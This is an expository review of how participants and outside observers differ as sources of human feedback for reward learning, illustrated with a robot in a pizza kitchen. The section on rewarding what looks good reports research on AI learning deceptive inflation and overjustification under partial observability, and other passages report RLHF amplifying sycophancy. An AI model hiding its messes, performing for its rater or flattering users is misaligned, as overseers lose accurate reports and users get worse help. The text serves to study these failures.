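# Feedback from participants and from outside observers in training AI to work with people

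## Two sources of feedback and how a reward is learned from them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. People rate or compare pieces of that behaviour, a program fits a numerical score to their judgments, and further training pushes the AI towards behaviour that scores well. The fitting step is called reward learning, and the score is called the reward. Developers use the method to turn language models into assistants, and roboticists use versions of it for tasks where nobody can write a good scoring rule by hand.

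When an AI works with a person, feedback on the AI can come from a participant or an observer. A participant acts in the task with the AI and also judges it. An observer judges the AI without acting in the task, either live or from a record such as a video. Both already exist in practice. A paid annotator who compares two chatbot answers to a stranger's question is an observer, while a user who clicks thumbs-down on an answer to their own question is closer to a participant. The difference matters most in a joint task, where the result depends on the actions of both the person and the AI, because the participant is then judging a result they helped to produce.

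### A pizza that goes out late

Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, set up a joint task of this kind in a laboratory. A robot arm fetched ingredients in clear plastic containers, and a person assembled pizzas from them. Two illuminated buttons let the person tell the robot whether its last action was acceptable, and a small second robot occasionally reminded people that they could give feedback. People had preferences about how the work should go as well as about the finished pizza: whether the cheese goes on before the sauce, say, or how many ingredients may sit on the shared workspace at once. (The study tested a method that learns such preferences from the button presses and the person's own actions together.)

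The experiment had no customer or deadline, but in a hypothetical version with both, an order is due at 7:00. The robot brings mushrooms while the cook is waiting for cheese. The cook pushes the mushrooms aside, waits, then puts pepperoni on the pizza by mistake and has to pick it off. The pizza leaves at 7:10. The cook and someone who watches the video the next morning can both judge how well the robot did, but their judgments may not match.

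Most work on teaching robots interactively has avoided the problem. Candon and colleagues point out that the person in those studies is commonly a dedicated teacher whose only job is to give feedback. Such a teacher is an observer in the terms used here.

### Ratings, comparisons and corrections

Feedback comes in several formats, but most of what follows involves three. A rating gives a single behaviour a number or a yes/no, such as two out of five for fetching the mushrooms. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two behaviours. In a correction, the rater improves on what the robot did, for instance by pushing its arm towards the cheese. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) note in *RLHF-Blender* that a correction converts easily into a comparison in which the corrected behaviour is preferred to the original.

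Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this by treating all three formats as choices. Their scheme needs the set of options the person could have picked and a mapping from each option to something the robot might do. For a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. For a correction, they are all the pushes the person could have given. For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the choice is between what the robot did and what the person *expected* it to do.

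On that last reading, the cook and an observer in the pizza kitchen can press the same button and mean different comparisons by it. The cook expected cheese, but an observer who cannot tell what the cook needed next may have expected nothing in particular. A program that guesses wrong about which options the person was comparing will infer the wrong reward.

All three formats are explicit feedback when the person means them as a judgment of the AI. Implicit feedback is evidence of a preference that a program infers from actions the person didn't mean as a judgment, such as the cook pushing the mushrooms aside. A participant produces plenty of implicit feedback by working, while an observer produces little beyond facial expressions such as a grimace.

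Explicit feedback also differs in who starts it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, separate proactive feedback, which people volunteer, from reactive feedback, which they give when a system prompts them. An annotator with a queue of videos answers every question, but the cook presses a button only by choice, so a program needs a way to interpret silence. Silence might mean that the cook approves, or that the cook's hands were too messy to press the button.

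### The Bradley-Terry rule

To learn from choices, a program needs a preference model: an assumed rule by which a rater's hidden valuation produces the feedback given. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule, after a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards the rater privately attaches to behaviours A and B. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the rater's choices follow those rewards.

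Suppose A is "robot brings the cheese first", with a reward of 2, and B is "robot brings the mushrooms first", with a reward of 1. With β = 1, the probability that the rater picks the cheese is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. At β = 5 the rater picks the cheese more than 99 times in 100, at β = 0.2 about 55 times, and at β = 0 the choice is random. The name "rationality" for β is slightly misleading, because a perfectly sensible cook in the middle of a rush can have a low β.

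The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score of 2 has no meaning on its own. The scale is also ambiguous because β multiplies the difference, so a gap of 1 at β = 2 predicts the same choices as a gap of 2 at β = 1. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) therefore gives each rater a separate β and estimates it before recovering the scale of that rater's reward. A program that pools cooks with annotators and skips this step will treat the cooks' distraction as evidence that they care less about cheese.

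*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions behind the rule: preferences are transitive, a single number can capture them, and comparisons are independent of one another and unaffected by who the annotator was. These assumptions often fail in practice, and the last is clearly doubtful here, because the question is whether it matters if the rater was a participant or an outside observer.

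### From choices to a trained robot

Fitting a reward means using the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. Suppose raters compare the two behaviours 100 times and choose the cheese 73 times. With β = 1, the reward gap that best fits these choices is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.99. With thousands of comparisons among many behaviours, the program searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, a standard statistical method.

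The reward is usually either a function of features (such as whether the cheese came before the sauce, or how many containers are on the table) or a neural network, rather than a list with one entry per behaviour. This makes the method practical because the reward can score behaviour that no human has rated. However, any quirk in the ratings also spreads to situations the raters never saw.

The robot is then trained by reinforcement learning, trying different behaviours and shifting towards those that the fitted reward scores highly. Designers usually add a penalty, of strength λ, for straying from the robot's starting behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal case for language models, in which training multiplies the original probability of each behaviour by exp(R/λ) and then rescales. If the robot starts out bringing cheese first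 half the time, the reward gap is 1 and λ is 0.5, the odds rise from 1:1 to about 7.4:1. The robot now brings cheese first 88% of the time, although raters preferred it only 73% of the time. With a smaller λ, this approaches 100%. Strengthening the behaviour that the reward favours is fine as long as the reward is right.

A wrong guess about β when fitting the reward can make the learned reward less accurate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found in simulated grid worlds that overestimating β hurts much more than underestimating it. To see why, suppose the cook values the cheese at 1 more than the mushrooms but picks the mushrooms by accident. A program that assumes β = 1 gives this mistake a 27% chance, so the mistake has little effect on what the program learns. If the program assumes β = 5 instead, the chance falls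 to 0.7%, and that one mistake nearly rules out the cook's true valuation.

Fitting β to data helped with some simulated people who were biased as well as noisy, such as short-sighted ones, but not with those who overrated their chances of a good outcome. In a test with real people, a fitted β improved learning from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the control was slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people found easy. The test had seven users, so its results are only suggestive. Still, a designer who has to guess β for a busy participant should guess low.

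### Four differences and the time of rating

Participants and observers differ in at least four ways, and it pays to keep them apart.

The first is information, and neither the cook nor the video provides all of it. The cook knows which ingredient was missing and how long the wait felt, while the video may show something the cook could not see, such as an obstacle behind them in the robot's path.

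Then there is stake. The cook faces the angry customer, and the annotator earns the same whether the pizza was late or not.

A participant's own contribution to a result is separate from their stake in it. The cook was responsible for the part of those ten minutes spent picking off pepperoni, so asking the cook why the order was late partly means asking the cook to judge their own work. Shapira and colleagues make a roughly similar conjecture about language models, which they did not test. They expect the learned reward to lean further towards agreeing with the user when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers than when independent labellers rate them, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs.

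The last factor is workload, the mental demand on a rater from the task, giving feedback, or both. The cook must build a pizza while deciding whether to press a button. The observer only has to rate, though an annotator who rates hundreds of videos in a day also gets tired.

In a real kitchen the four differences occur together, but they can be separated. A restaurant owner watching on a camera has a stake but has contributed nothing, while a stranger watching through a camera on the cook's head has much of the cook's information and no stake. An experimenter can therefore vary one difference while holding the others roughly constant.

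The time of rating is a fifth variable, easily confused with the other four. A cook can press the button at 6:52 or rate a replay after closing.

| Who rates, and when | Acted in the task | Busy with the pizza while rating | Knows that the order was late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, at 6:52 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cook, from a replay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Observer, live at 6:52 | No | No | No |
| Observer, from a record | No | No | Only if the record includes the ending |

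A study that compares the cook's button presses at 6:52 with an annotator's ratings of the full video changes every column at once. If the two disagree, there is no way to tell whether the cause was taking part, being busy or knowing the ending. Position in the session can matter too. Metz and colleagues warn that people may judge the same behaviour differently at different stages of working with an AI, as they learn and adapt.

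### Random and systematic error

Each of these differences can introduce error, and the effect on training depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Random error varies unpredictably from one judgment to the next, with no consistent direction, while systematic error keeps shifting judgments the same way.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses a very simple model of random error, in which the rater pays attention with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. If the cook pays attention 80% of the time, the 73% preference for cheese appears in the labels as about 68%. The fitted gap shrinks from 0.99 to 0.77, but cheese still ranks higher, and more data makes that ordering more certain. More data also reduces the effect of sampling luck. If raters are truly split 50:50, a hundred labels will usually show a split between 40% and 60%, and ten thousand will usually land within one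 percentage point of 50%.

This reassurance depends on the noise being spread evenly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) works through a case with three options and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. In a kitchen version with round numbers, the cook prefers cheese first to mushrooms first, and either to a robot that brings nothing. But the cook attends badly whenever cheese is one of the options, so the cook chooses cheese over mushrooms only 52.5% of the time and cheese over nothing only 52.5% of the time, while choosing mushrooms over nothing 62% of the time. The best-fitting rewards are 0 for nothing, 0.27 for cheese and 0.33 for mushrooms. They rank mushrooms above cheese, even though cheese won the direct comparison, and more data of the same kind will not fix this. The problem is a realistic worry for a participant whose workload peaks at particular moments of the task.

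Systematic error is worse, because more data only increases confidence in the wrong answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate its effect when raters are under strain. They present a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, not measurements, but the same arithmetic applies to any bias that a group of raters shares. Suppose two robot behaviours, hurrying and working steadily, are equally good, and a fifth of the labels come from cooks in a rush, who are 15 percentage points more likely to favour hurrying. The overall preference for hurrying moves from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward gap from 0 to about 0.12. With a weak penalty of λ = 0.1, even this small gap makes a robot that used to hurry half the time hurry 77% of the time.

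Getting feedback from more cooks does not help if they all work the same rush. Shared conditions also reduce how much information the ratings carry. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, a thousand raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Evidence from language models suggests that a biased reward produces biased behaviour. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a mistaken belief and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they chose the top-scoring answer from larger batches, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The experiment did not involve an assembly task, but the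 step from reward to behaviour is the same for a robot.

Experimenters can detect random error fairly easily by showing a rater the same behaviour twice and checking whether the answer changes. Detecting systematic error requires an outside standard, such as behaviour whose true quality the experimenter already knows. Agreement among raters is not enough, because they may share a bias. A gap between cooks' and observers' feedback is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which group is wrong, or even that either is. The cook's dislike of waiting belongs in the reward if the robot's job is to suit the cook, but it may be a bias that the designer has to remove if the job is to get pizzas to customers on time.

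## How closely observers' ratings match participants' ratings

To find out how far participants and observers differ, researchers have both groups judge the same interactions. In most of these studies, one person talks to a chatbot and rates it, and other people later read or watch the conversation and answer the same questions. A chat is a joint task only in a weak sense, since it involves no physical work, so it is somewhat uncertain how well the results apply to physical tasks. But the raters differ in much the same ways as the cook and the annotator.

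### Two sets of ratings for 1,920 conversations

The most direct comparison is *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024), which used 1,920 existing conversations with four chatbots from before ChatGPT. The participants had acted out assigned emotional situations, then rated the conversation overall and on qualities such as politeness and empathy. Svikhnushina and Pu paid three other people per conversation to read the transcript and answer the same questions.

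The readers barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement among raters, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Readers' scores for single conversations didn't match participants' scores well. The correlation between them was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, readers and participants would put two randomly chosen conversations in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But when Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the scores for each chatbot, the correlation rose to 0.97.

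GPT-4 also scored the transcripts, following detailed instructions, and its scores matched the participants' ratings better than the human readers' scores did. Its correlation for single conversations was 0.58, which corresponds to putting about 70% of pairs of conversations in the same order as the participants did. GPT-4 had no more information than the readers about what the participants had felt, so missing information can't fully explain why the readers did badly.

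The 0.97 correlation overstates how closely the readers' ratings matched the participants', because one very bad chatbot can push up an ordinary correlation even if the raters disagree about the rest. The correlation between the two groups' rankings was only 0.61, which could easily be chance with so few data points. The reported significance level implies there were eight, presumably because each chatbot was counted once for happy situations and once for unhappy ones. The readers' scores clearly separated only one chatbot from the others. Participants rated the chatbots differently in happy and unhappy situations, but the readers' scores showed no such difference.

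### Why averages agree when episodes do not

Even so, two groups can disagree about single episodes and agree about averages. Suppose a restaurant chain tries out several robots for 480 shifts each, the same as the number of conversations each chatbot had. A cook's rating of a shift is the robot's general quality plus something particular to that shift. An observer's rating is the same general quality plus a particular part unrelated to the cook's. Suppose also that general quality has a standard deviation of half a point across robots, and the particular parts have a standard deviation of one point.

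For single shifts, the expected correlation between cook and observer is the shared variance divided by the total:

0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

Averaging over 480 shifts divides the variance of the particular parts by 480, and the correlation becomes:

0.5² / (0.5² + 1²/480) ≈ 0.99

The averages agree almost perfectly, yet in this example the observer has no idea which of a robot's shifts the cook liked.

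Averaging ratings over all of a robot's episodes is fine if the chain only wants to know which robot to buy. In reward learning, the program also has to learn what the robot should do differently, such as bringing cheese instead of mushrooms at 6:52. That information lies in the differences between episodes, which averaging removes.

Observers' ratings have to match participants' ratings on average for each kind of situation, such as when a cook is waiting for cheese. Individual ratings can differ, because random errors tend to cancel out.

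### How much of the gap is noise

A correlation of 0.32 could mean that observers see things differently from participants, or just that individual observers rate inconsistently. Using more observers would fix the second problem.

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, measured how much they would help. They asked crowd workers to read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and to rate each from the point of view of the person seeking a film. The reliability of an average of k raters is:

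reliability = V / (V + E/k)

V is the variance from real differences between conversations, and E is the variance from everything else, including differences in how strict raters are. For satisfaction, a single rater's score had a reliability of 0.30, and the average of about five raters' scores had a reliability of 0.69. Reliability was lower for softer qualities, such as how human the recommender seemed, at 0.12 for a single rater and 0.41 for the average.

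Much of the disagreement arose because some raters were stricter than others. When Müller and colleagues used a measure that did not adjust for this, single-rater reliability fell to zero on nearly every question. This favours pairwise comparisons, because a rater's strictness applies to both options.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the noise in Svikhnushina and Pu's data. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one reader, 0.11 for one reader becomes about 0.27 for an average of three. The correlation between that average and anything else should not exceed the square root of 0.27, or 0.52. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.32 by 0.52 gives about 0.6, which a very large group of readers might have reached and which is close to GPT-4's result. Noise therefore probably explains a good part of the readers' shortfall.

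The remaining disagreement is harder to explain because participants' ratings are noisy too. An experimenter can reduce the noise in readers' ratings by hiring more readers and averaging their ratings, but each conversation has only one participant to rate it.

### Observers who agree with each other

Reliable observers can still be wrong about the participant. Müller and colleagues could not check this because they had no ratings from the people in the conversations. Yanai, Murata and colleagues (2018) were able to check it in *Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions from Inside and Outside*. In their study, 24 people each had two short conversations with Pepper, a humanoid robot, which followed an outgoing script in one and a reserved script in the other. Fifteen other people watched videos of the conversations.

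The observers rated how satisfied the person in the video seemed, and their combined score was reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89. This is not comparable with Krippendorff's alpha because it describes all fifteen observers together. The equivalent for a single observer is roughly 0.35, similar to Müller and colleagues' figure. But the observers' scores correlated with participants' own satisfaction at only 0.39 for the outgoing robot and 0.12 for the reserved one, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

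On average, participants found the reserved robot smoother to talk to and tended to be more satisfied with it, while observers tended to think that people were more satisfied with the outgoing one. Both differences in satisfaction narrowly missed significance, and the study was small, so the disagreement may be due to chance. If the disagreement is real, the observers' error is systematic, and a robot trained on their ratings would become more outgoing than the people talking to it wanted.

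### Experts, videos and newer chatbots

Ordinary crowd workers may be poor observers. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) instead used an expert, one of its two researchers, who had over three years' experience with dialogue systems. The expert rated 100 conversations that users had already rated in the Alexa Prize, a university chatbot competition, with 20 conversations at each user rating from 1 to 5.

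Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, was 0.13 for the expert and the users. It rose to 0.22 when Finch and Choi only distinguished low ratings (1 or 2) from the rest. Their counts imply that the expert and the users agreed on this distinction for about 60 conversations, compared with 49 expected by chance. The expert was also harsher, giving top marks to 3 conversations, while the users gave them to 20. With only one expert, though, we can't separate expertise from personal taste.

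Video gives observers more information than a transcript does. Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023), in *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, recorded people making small talk in Japanese with an animated character controlled by a hidden human operator. Immediately afterwards, 60 participants watched their own video and rated how much they were enjoying themselves at each exchange. Five observers rated the same videos.

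The correlation between a participant's ratings and the observers' average rating had a mean of 0.43, but ranged from 0.01 to 0.79 across participants. Enjoyment evidently shows more in some people than in others. The participants rated from a replay, as the observers did, so the mismatch can't be due to participants being busy while they rated.

Komatani and colleagues also asked both groups 18 questions about the conversation as a whole, such as whether it was boring, friendly or well coordinated. A single underlying dimension, roughly good versus bad, accounted for 79% of the variation in observers' answers but only 48% in participants'. Some of this difference arises because the observers' answers were averages of five people, and averaging removes individual differences. But Müller and colleagues found a similar halo effect, in which a general impression influences the answer to every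 question. A designer who asks observers to rate a robot separately for speed, tact and helpfulness may therefore get three similar scores.

These chatbots are all outdated now. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are also outdated but far more fluent. Users rated how much they liked a conversation and how similar the chatbot's style was to their own. For 96 of the 314 conversations, three observers answered the same questions as if they were the user.

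Users' and observers' ratings still did not match closely when the chatbots were better. For liking, the correlation was 0.14 in conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 in conversations about factual topics. For similarity of style, it was −0.28 and 0.01 respectively, so observers' ratings were no guide to users' ratings. The averages were again close despite this disagreement, with mean liking in the emotional conversations at 3.47 out of 5 for users and 3.50 for observers.

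Style seemed to matter to the users. Their own ratings of similarity correlated at 0.75 and 0.67 with how much they liked the conversation. A halo effect could also produce these correlations, since the same person gave both ratings.

In one conversation, a user began rather formally, talking about doing taxes, while the chatbot kept saying "Ah" and "huh". The user gradually became less formal. Observers gave the pair 4.33 out of 5 for similarity, and the user gave 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user minded having to adjust, while the observers noticed that the styles had converged by the end. Similarly, observers watching a video of a cook who has learned to work around a clumsy robot could easily think that the two work well together.

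### Comparisons with current models

The 2026 studies use stronger models, but they tend to replace the participant with a simulated user. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), AI agents operate a computer on behalf of an AI "persona", which then rates its satisfaction from 1 to 5. Two human annotators rated the same 990 results, and each matched the persona's score exactly about 37% of the time. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.37 for one annotator and 0.44 for the other. Both values are higher than the one for Finch and Choi's expert, but the measures differ, and a persona has no private frustration that annotators could overlook.

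Observers also disagree when they make comparisons, the usual format for reward learning. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators judged which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying. They gave the same answer 47.4% of the time when they could also answer "about the same", and 65.1% when ties were left out. Language models acting as judges agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other, at 59.0% with ties and 76.3% without. The reason may be that single annotators are noisy and the models are more consistent, as seemed to be the case with GPT-4. This result doesn't show that the models can predict what a real user would prefer, because the annotators were observers too.

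Observers can agree much more when the question is narrower. *MP-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents in group conversations. Three annotators judged whether an agent's behaviour in a discussion was appropriate, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.745, compared with Svikhnushina and Pu's 0.11 for overall quality. The studies differ in other ways, but observers can probably judge whether a robot brought what the cook asked for more reliably than whether it was a good partner.

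### Who is right

Deciding whether participants or observers give better ratings requires a standard independent of both. For search engines, *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) instead assumes that real searchers are right and checks outside judges' labels against preferences collected from searchers during their own searches.

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, tested that assumption. They asked paid assessors to contribute searches they had made for their own reasons. Each search then went to its owner and five other assessors, who saw two sets of ten results side by side and chose the better set. The assessors weren't told which searches were their own.

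In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set of search results worse. In one, they removed the third word from a long query and used the results for the shortened query, so "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" became "Chase Freedom double warranty". An assessor scored +1 for choosing the better set, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse one.

Owners had the higher average score in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. It was small, at most 0.049 points. But the number of assessors needed to detect a change falls with the square of the average score, so small gains in accuracy can save a lot of work:

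| How the researchers made the worse set | Owners needed | Non-owners needed |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower-ranked results after the first | 19 | 24 |
| Swapped results within the top ten | 191 | 322 |
| Two lower-ranked results moved near the top | 60 | 60 |
| One slightly lower-ranked result moved up | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Third word dropped from the query | 24 | 43 |

This is good evidence that the person with the need can be the better judge, with two reservations. Judgements counted as better if they were closer to Google's own ranking, which is right on average but not for every search. Owners might also have recognised results they had seen before. The first experiment guarded against this by using results from far down the list in both sets, and owners still did significantly better.

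A sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Non-owners disliked it, while owners were about neutral, which matched the measurements from live traffic. Chouldechova and Mease could not reveal what the change was, so readers cannot check this result for themselves.

They also cite an earlier study by Ellen Voorhees, in which comparisons of whole search systems changed little depending on whether the judges had written the topics themselves. That fits the pattern of averages agreeing when individual judgments don't. The student assessors in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) reached a fair level of agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.425, but the paper still cites Chouldechova and Mease as a reason to be cautious about its labels.

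Like the cook, a searcher knows what they needed. But the searchers judged results they had not helped to produce, and they did so without hurry. People who work with an AI can be wrong when they report how much it helped.

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, had 350 people solve crosswords with help from one of four language models. Participants found TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved the share of letters they got right on only one puzzle, and on another they did worse with it. Lee and colleagues suspect that participants found wrong answers helpful because they were fluent and confident. The experiment had no outside observers, so it shows only that participants can misjudge the help they get.

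In another of their experiments, people edited summaries written by the same four models, and both the editors and outside raters gave ratings. The editors again found TextDavinci the most helpful, rating it 4.2 out of 5 against 3.4 for a smaller model, TextBabbage. The outside raters, however, judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries to be consistent with the original article, against 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage copied long passages word for word, which avoids mistakes but left people with more editing to do. Both groups could be right, because the editors were judging the summaries as starting points and the outside raters were judging them as finished texts. Training on the consistency ratings alone would still have favoured the model that made more work for its users.

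Outside observers can be just as poor at judging success. *GAUGE* (2026) studies agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, such as handling airline bookings. A human panel read the conversations and rated how satisfying they were. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations rated satisfying and 57.3% of all conversations, so a good rating gave essentially no information about success. A language-model judge given the rules the agent had to follow did better, but one that was shown neither the task nor the agent's actions behind the scenes had the same trouble as the panel.

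## What each rater can see, feel and know

Participants and observers disagree partly because they perceive different parts of the same episode. The cook in the pizza kitchen knows what they need next and feels the robot's arm brush past their elbow. But the cook has their back to the walk-in fridge and doesn't know what the robot does in there. An observer with a recording can pause it at 6:52, replay the moment and compare it with the same moment on another night, which the cook can't do while working. But the recording doesn't show what the cook intends. A cook who stands still may be waiting for cheese or just reading the order.

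Short clips make this worse. Designers like them because a rating of ten seconds points to a particular action, while a rating of a whole shift could be about anything the robot did. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work in which people's choices between clips followed total reward less closely than regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. An observer can't judge regret without knowing what the best action was, and for a robot that fetches things for a cook, that depends on what the cook wanted.

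### Rewarding what looks good

Suppose the robot can fetch cheese from the fridge carefully or in a rush. Getting the cheese is worth 2 to the cook, and the longer wait for a careful fetch subtracts 0.5. A rushed fetch avoids that wait, but half the time the robot knocks a tub of tomatoes onto the fridge floor, which subtracts 3. The cook sees only the cheese arriving, and suspects a spill in one out of ten fast deliveries.

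| Way of fetching | Real value, on average | Value as it looks to the cook |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rushed | 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 | 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7 |

The cook's feedback therefore favours rushing. With β = 1 the preference is slight, about 55% to 45%, but training with a weak penalty of λ = 0.1 increases how often the robot rushes from 50% to 88% of the time. The cook would have to suspect a spill more than one time in six for the feedback to favour care. An observer whose camera points at the worktop misses the same spills as the cook, so adding more such observers wouldn't help, but putting a camera in the fridge would.

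Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out the general theory in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, a rater who sees only part of an episode forms a belief about what happened and, from that belief, an expected total reward. The rater then chooses between episodes by the Bradley-Terry rule, using the expected reward instead of the true one. A program that wrongly assumes the rater saw everything learns how good each episode looks to the rater, which is 1.7 for a rushed fetch.

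Assuming that the same events always produce the same view, Lang and colleagues prove that when the behaviour that looks best isn't actually the best, the trained AI must show at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the rater overestimates the AI more than they would have overestimated the best behaviour, and the AI scores higher as a result. Rushing to the fridge is an example. The definition doesn't require the robot to intend anything.

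The other fault is overjustification, in which the AI gives up real value to be seen doing well. Suppose the robot could spend quiet moments tidying the fridge, which is worth 1. From the worktop, the cook can't tell this from idling and thinks there is only a 30% chance that the robot is tidying, so the work appears to be worth 0.3. If the robot carries the tubs out and sorts them on the cook's table instead, the clutter reduces the value by 0.4, but the cook can see the work and values it at the full remaining 0.6. The robot therefore learns to sort tubs on the table. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

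A more suspicious rater is therefore not a general solution, since too little suspicion encourages hidden messes and too much encourages showing off.

Could the program correct for the blind spot if it knew exactly what the cook suspected? Sometimes. In the tidying case it could work backwards from 0.3 to the true value of 1. In the rushing case it can't, because clean and messy rushes look identical and the cook's choices reveal only their weighted average:

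0.9 × (value of a clean rush) + 0.1 × (value of a rush with a spill) = 1.7

The true values, 2 and −1, fit this equation. So do 1 and 8, and a robot that learned those values would knock over tomatoes on purpose. More ratings from the same position would not rule out the wrong values.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater and a software agent that could hide error messages or print needlessly long logs. Ordinary reward learning did not find the best behaviour in any of the four settings. Learning that accounted for what the rater could see found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that where no ambiguity of the tomato kind remains, a slightly wrong guess about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the learned values. That is encouraging, but the program in these tests knew the simulated rater's beliefs exactly,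 and a designer would have to find out what a real cook suspects about the fridge.

The model also assumes that the rater doesn't know how the AI generally behaves. A cook who knew that half of all rushed fetches end in a spill, and who reasoned perfectly, would value rushing at 0.5 without looking in the fridge. Participants may have an advantage here over annotators, who never have to mop the fridge. The cook who mops it at closing time soon learns how often the robot makes a mess.

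### Wrong beliefs about how the task works

A rater who sees everything that happened can still misjudge what could have happened. For example, an observer may mistakenly think that a robot's gripper can't hold glass jars safely, and give the robot a lower rating for carrying one even though nothing broke.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether such beliefs change feedback. They asked 211 people, mostly students, to help an elf called Elfie plan routes across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. Each person saw the grid as either grass or ice. The researchers then told them, at random, either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal stayed the same, and participants never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't check what they had been told.

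People rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge of the holes. They then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to replan. The researchers scored the feedback by whether the resulting routes were closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground.

Compared with the warning, the message that the ground was stable lowered perceived risk, as intended, by about 1.3 standard deviations on grass and 0.9 on ice. People who saw less risk favoured routes closer to the holes. By lowering perceived risk, the message shifted feedback by 0.59 standard deviations on grass and 0.33 on ice, and both estimates were clearly different from zero. It shifted feedback by a further 0.48 and 0.66 independently of perceived risk. The total shift was roughly one standard deviation on either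 background, a large effect for a few lines of text.

The trial is strong evidence that telling people something different about the world changes their feedback. The evidence that it does so by changing their beliefs is a little weaker, because the experimenters randomised the message, not the belief. Some people may have taken the message as a hint about which route to pick, though Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground and never recommending a route. The leftover effect could also arise because a single five-point question measures belief only crudely.

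Researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. Designers who suspect that raters misunderstand the task therefore shouldn't expect to fix this by replacing comparisons with corrections.

Shaheen and colleagues did not train an AI on the feedback, but it's fairly clear that a program that assumes raters understand the ground would wrongly conclude that the frightened ones prefer long walks. In an earlier study that Shaheen and colleagues summarise, Ze Gong and Yu Zhang showed that ignoring mistaken beliefs can lead a program to infer the opposite of what a person wants. The error can also remain after the belief has changed. If the restaurant fits a better gripper, an observer who only wanted to avoid broken glass will be happy to see the robot carry jars, but a reward that counts jars as bad will still penalise them.

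All 211 people in the trial were observers as defined here, so it can't show whether participants would have made fewer mistakes. Working with a robot ought to correct some false beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may stop an AI from ever trying the action that would prove that person wrong. A cook who never lets the robot fetch the glass jars will never find out that it can carry them, while an observer with recordings from fifty kitchens might know quite well how often robots break them.

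Participants' beliefs also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even methods that allow for human error have mostly assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed. Such a method would interpret a new cook's feedback the same way in the first week as in the tenth.

### Watching a robot and standing in front of it

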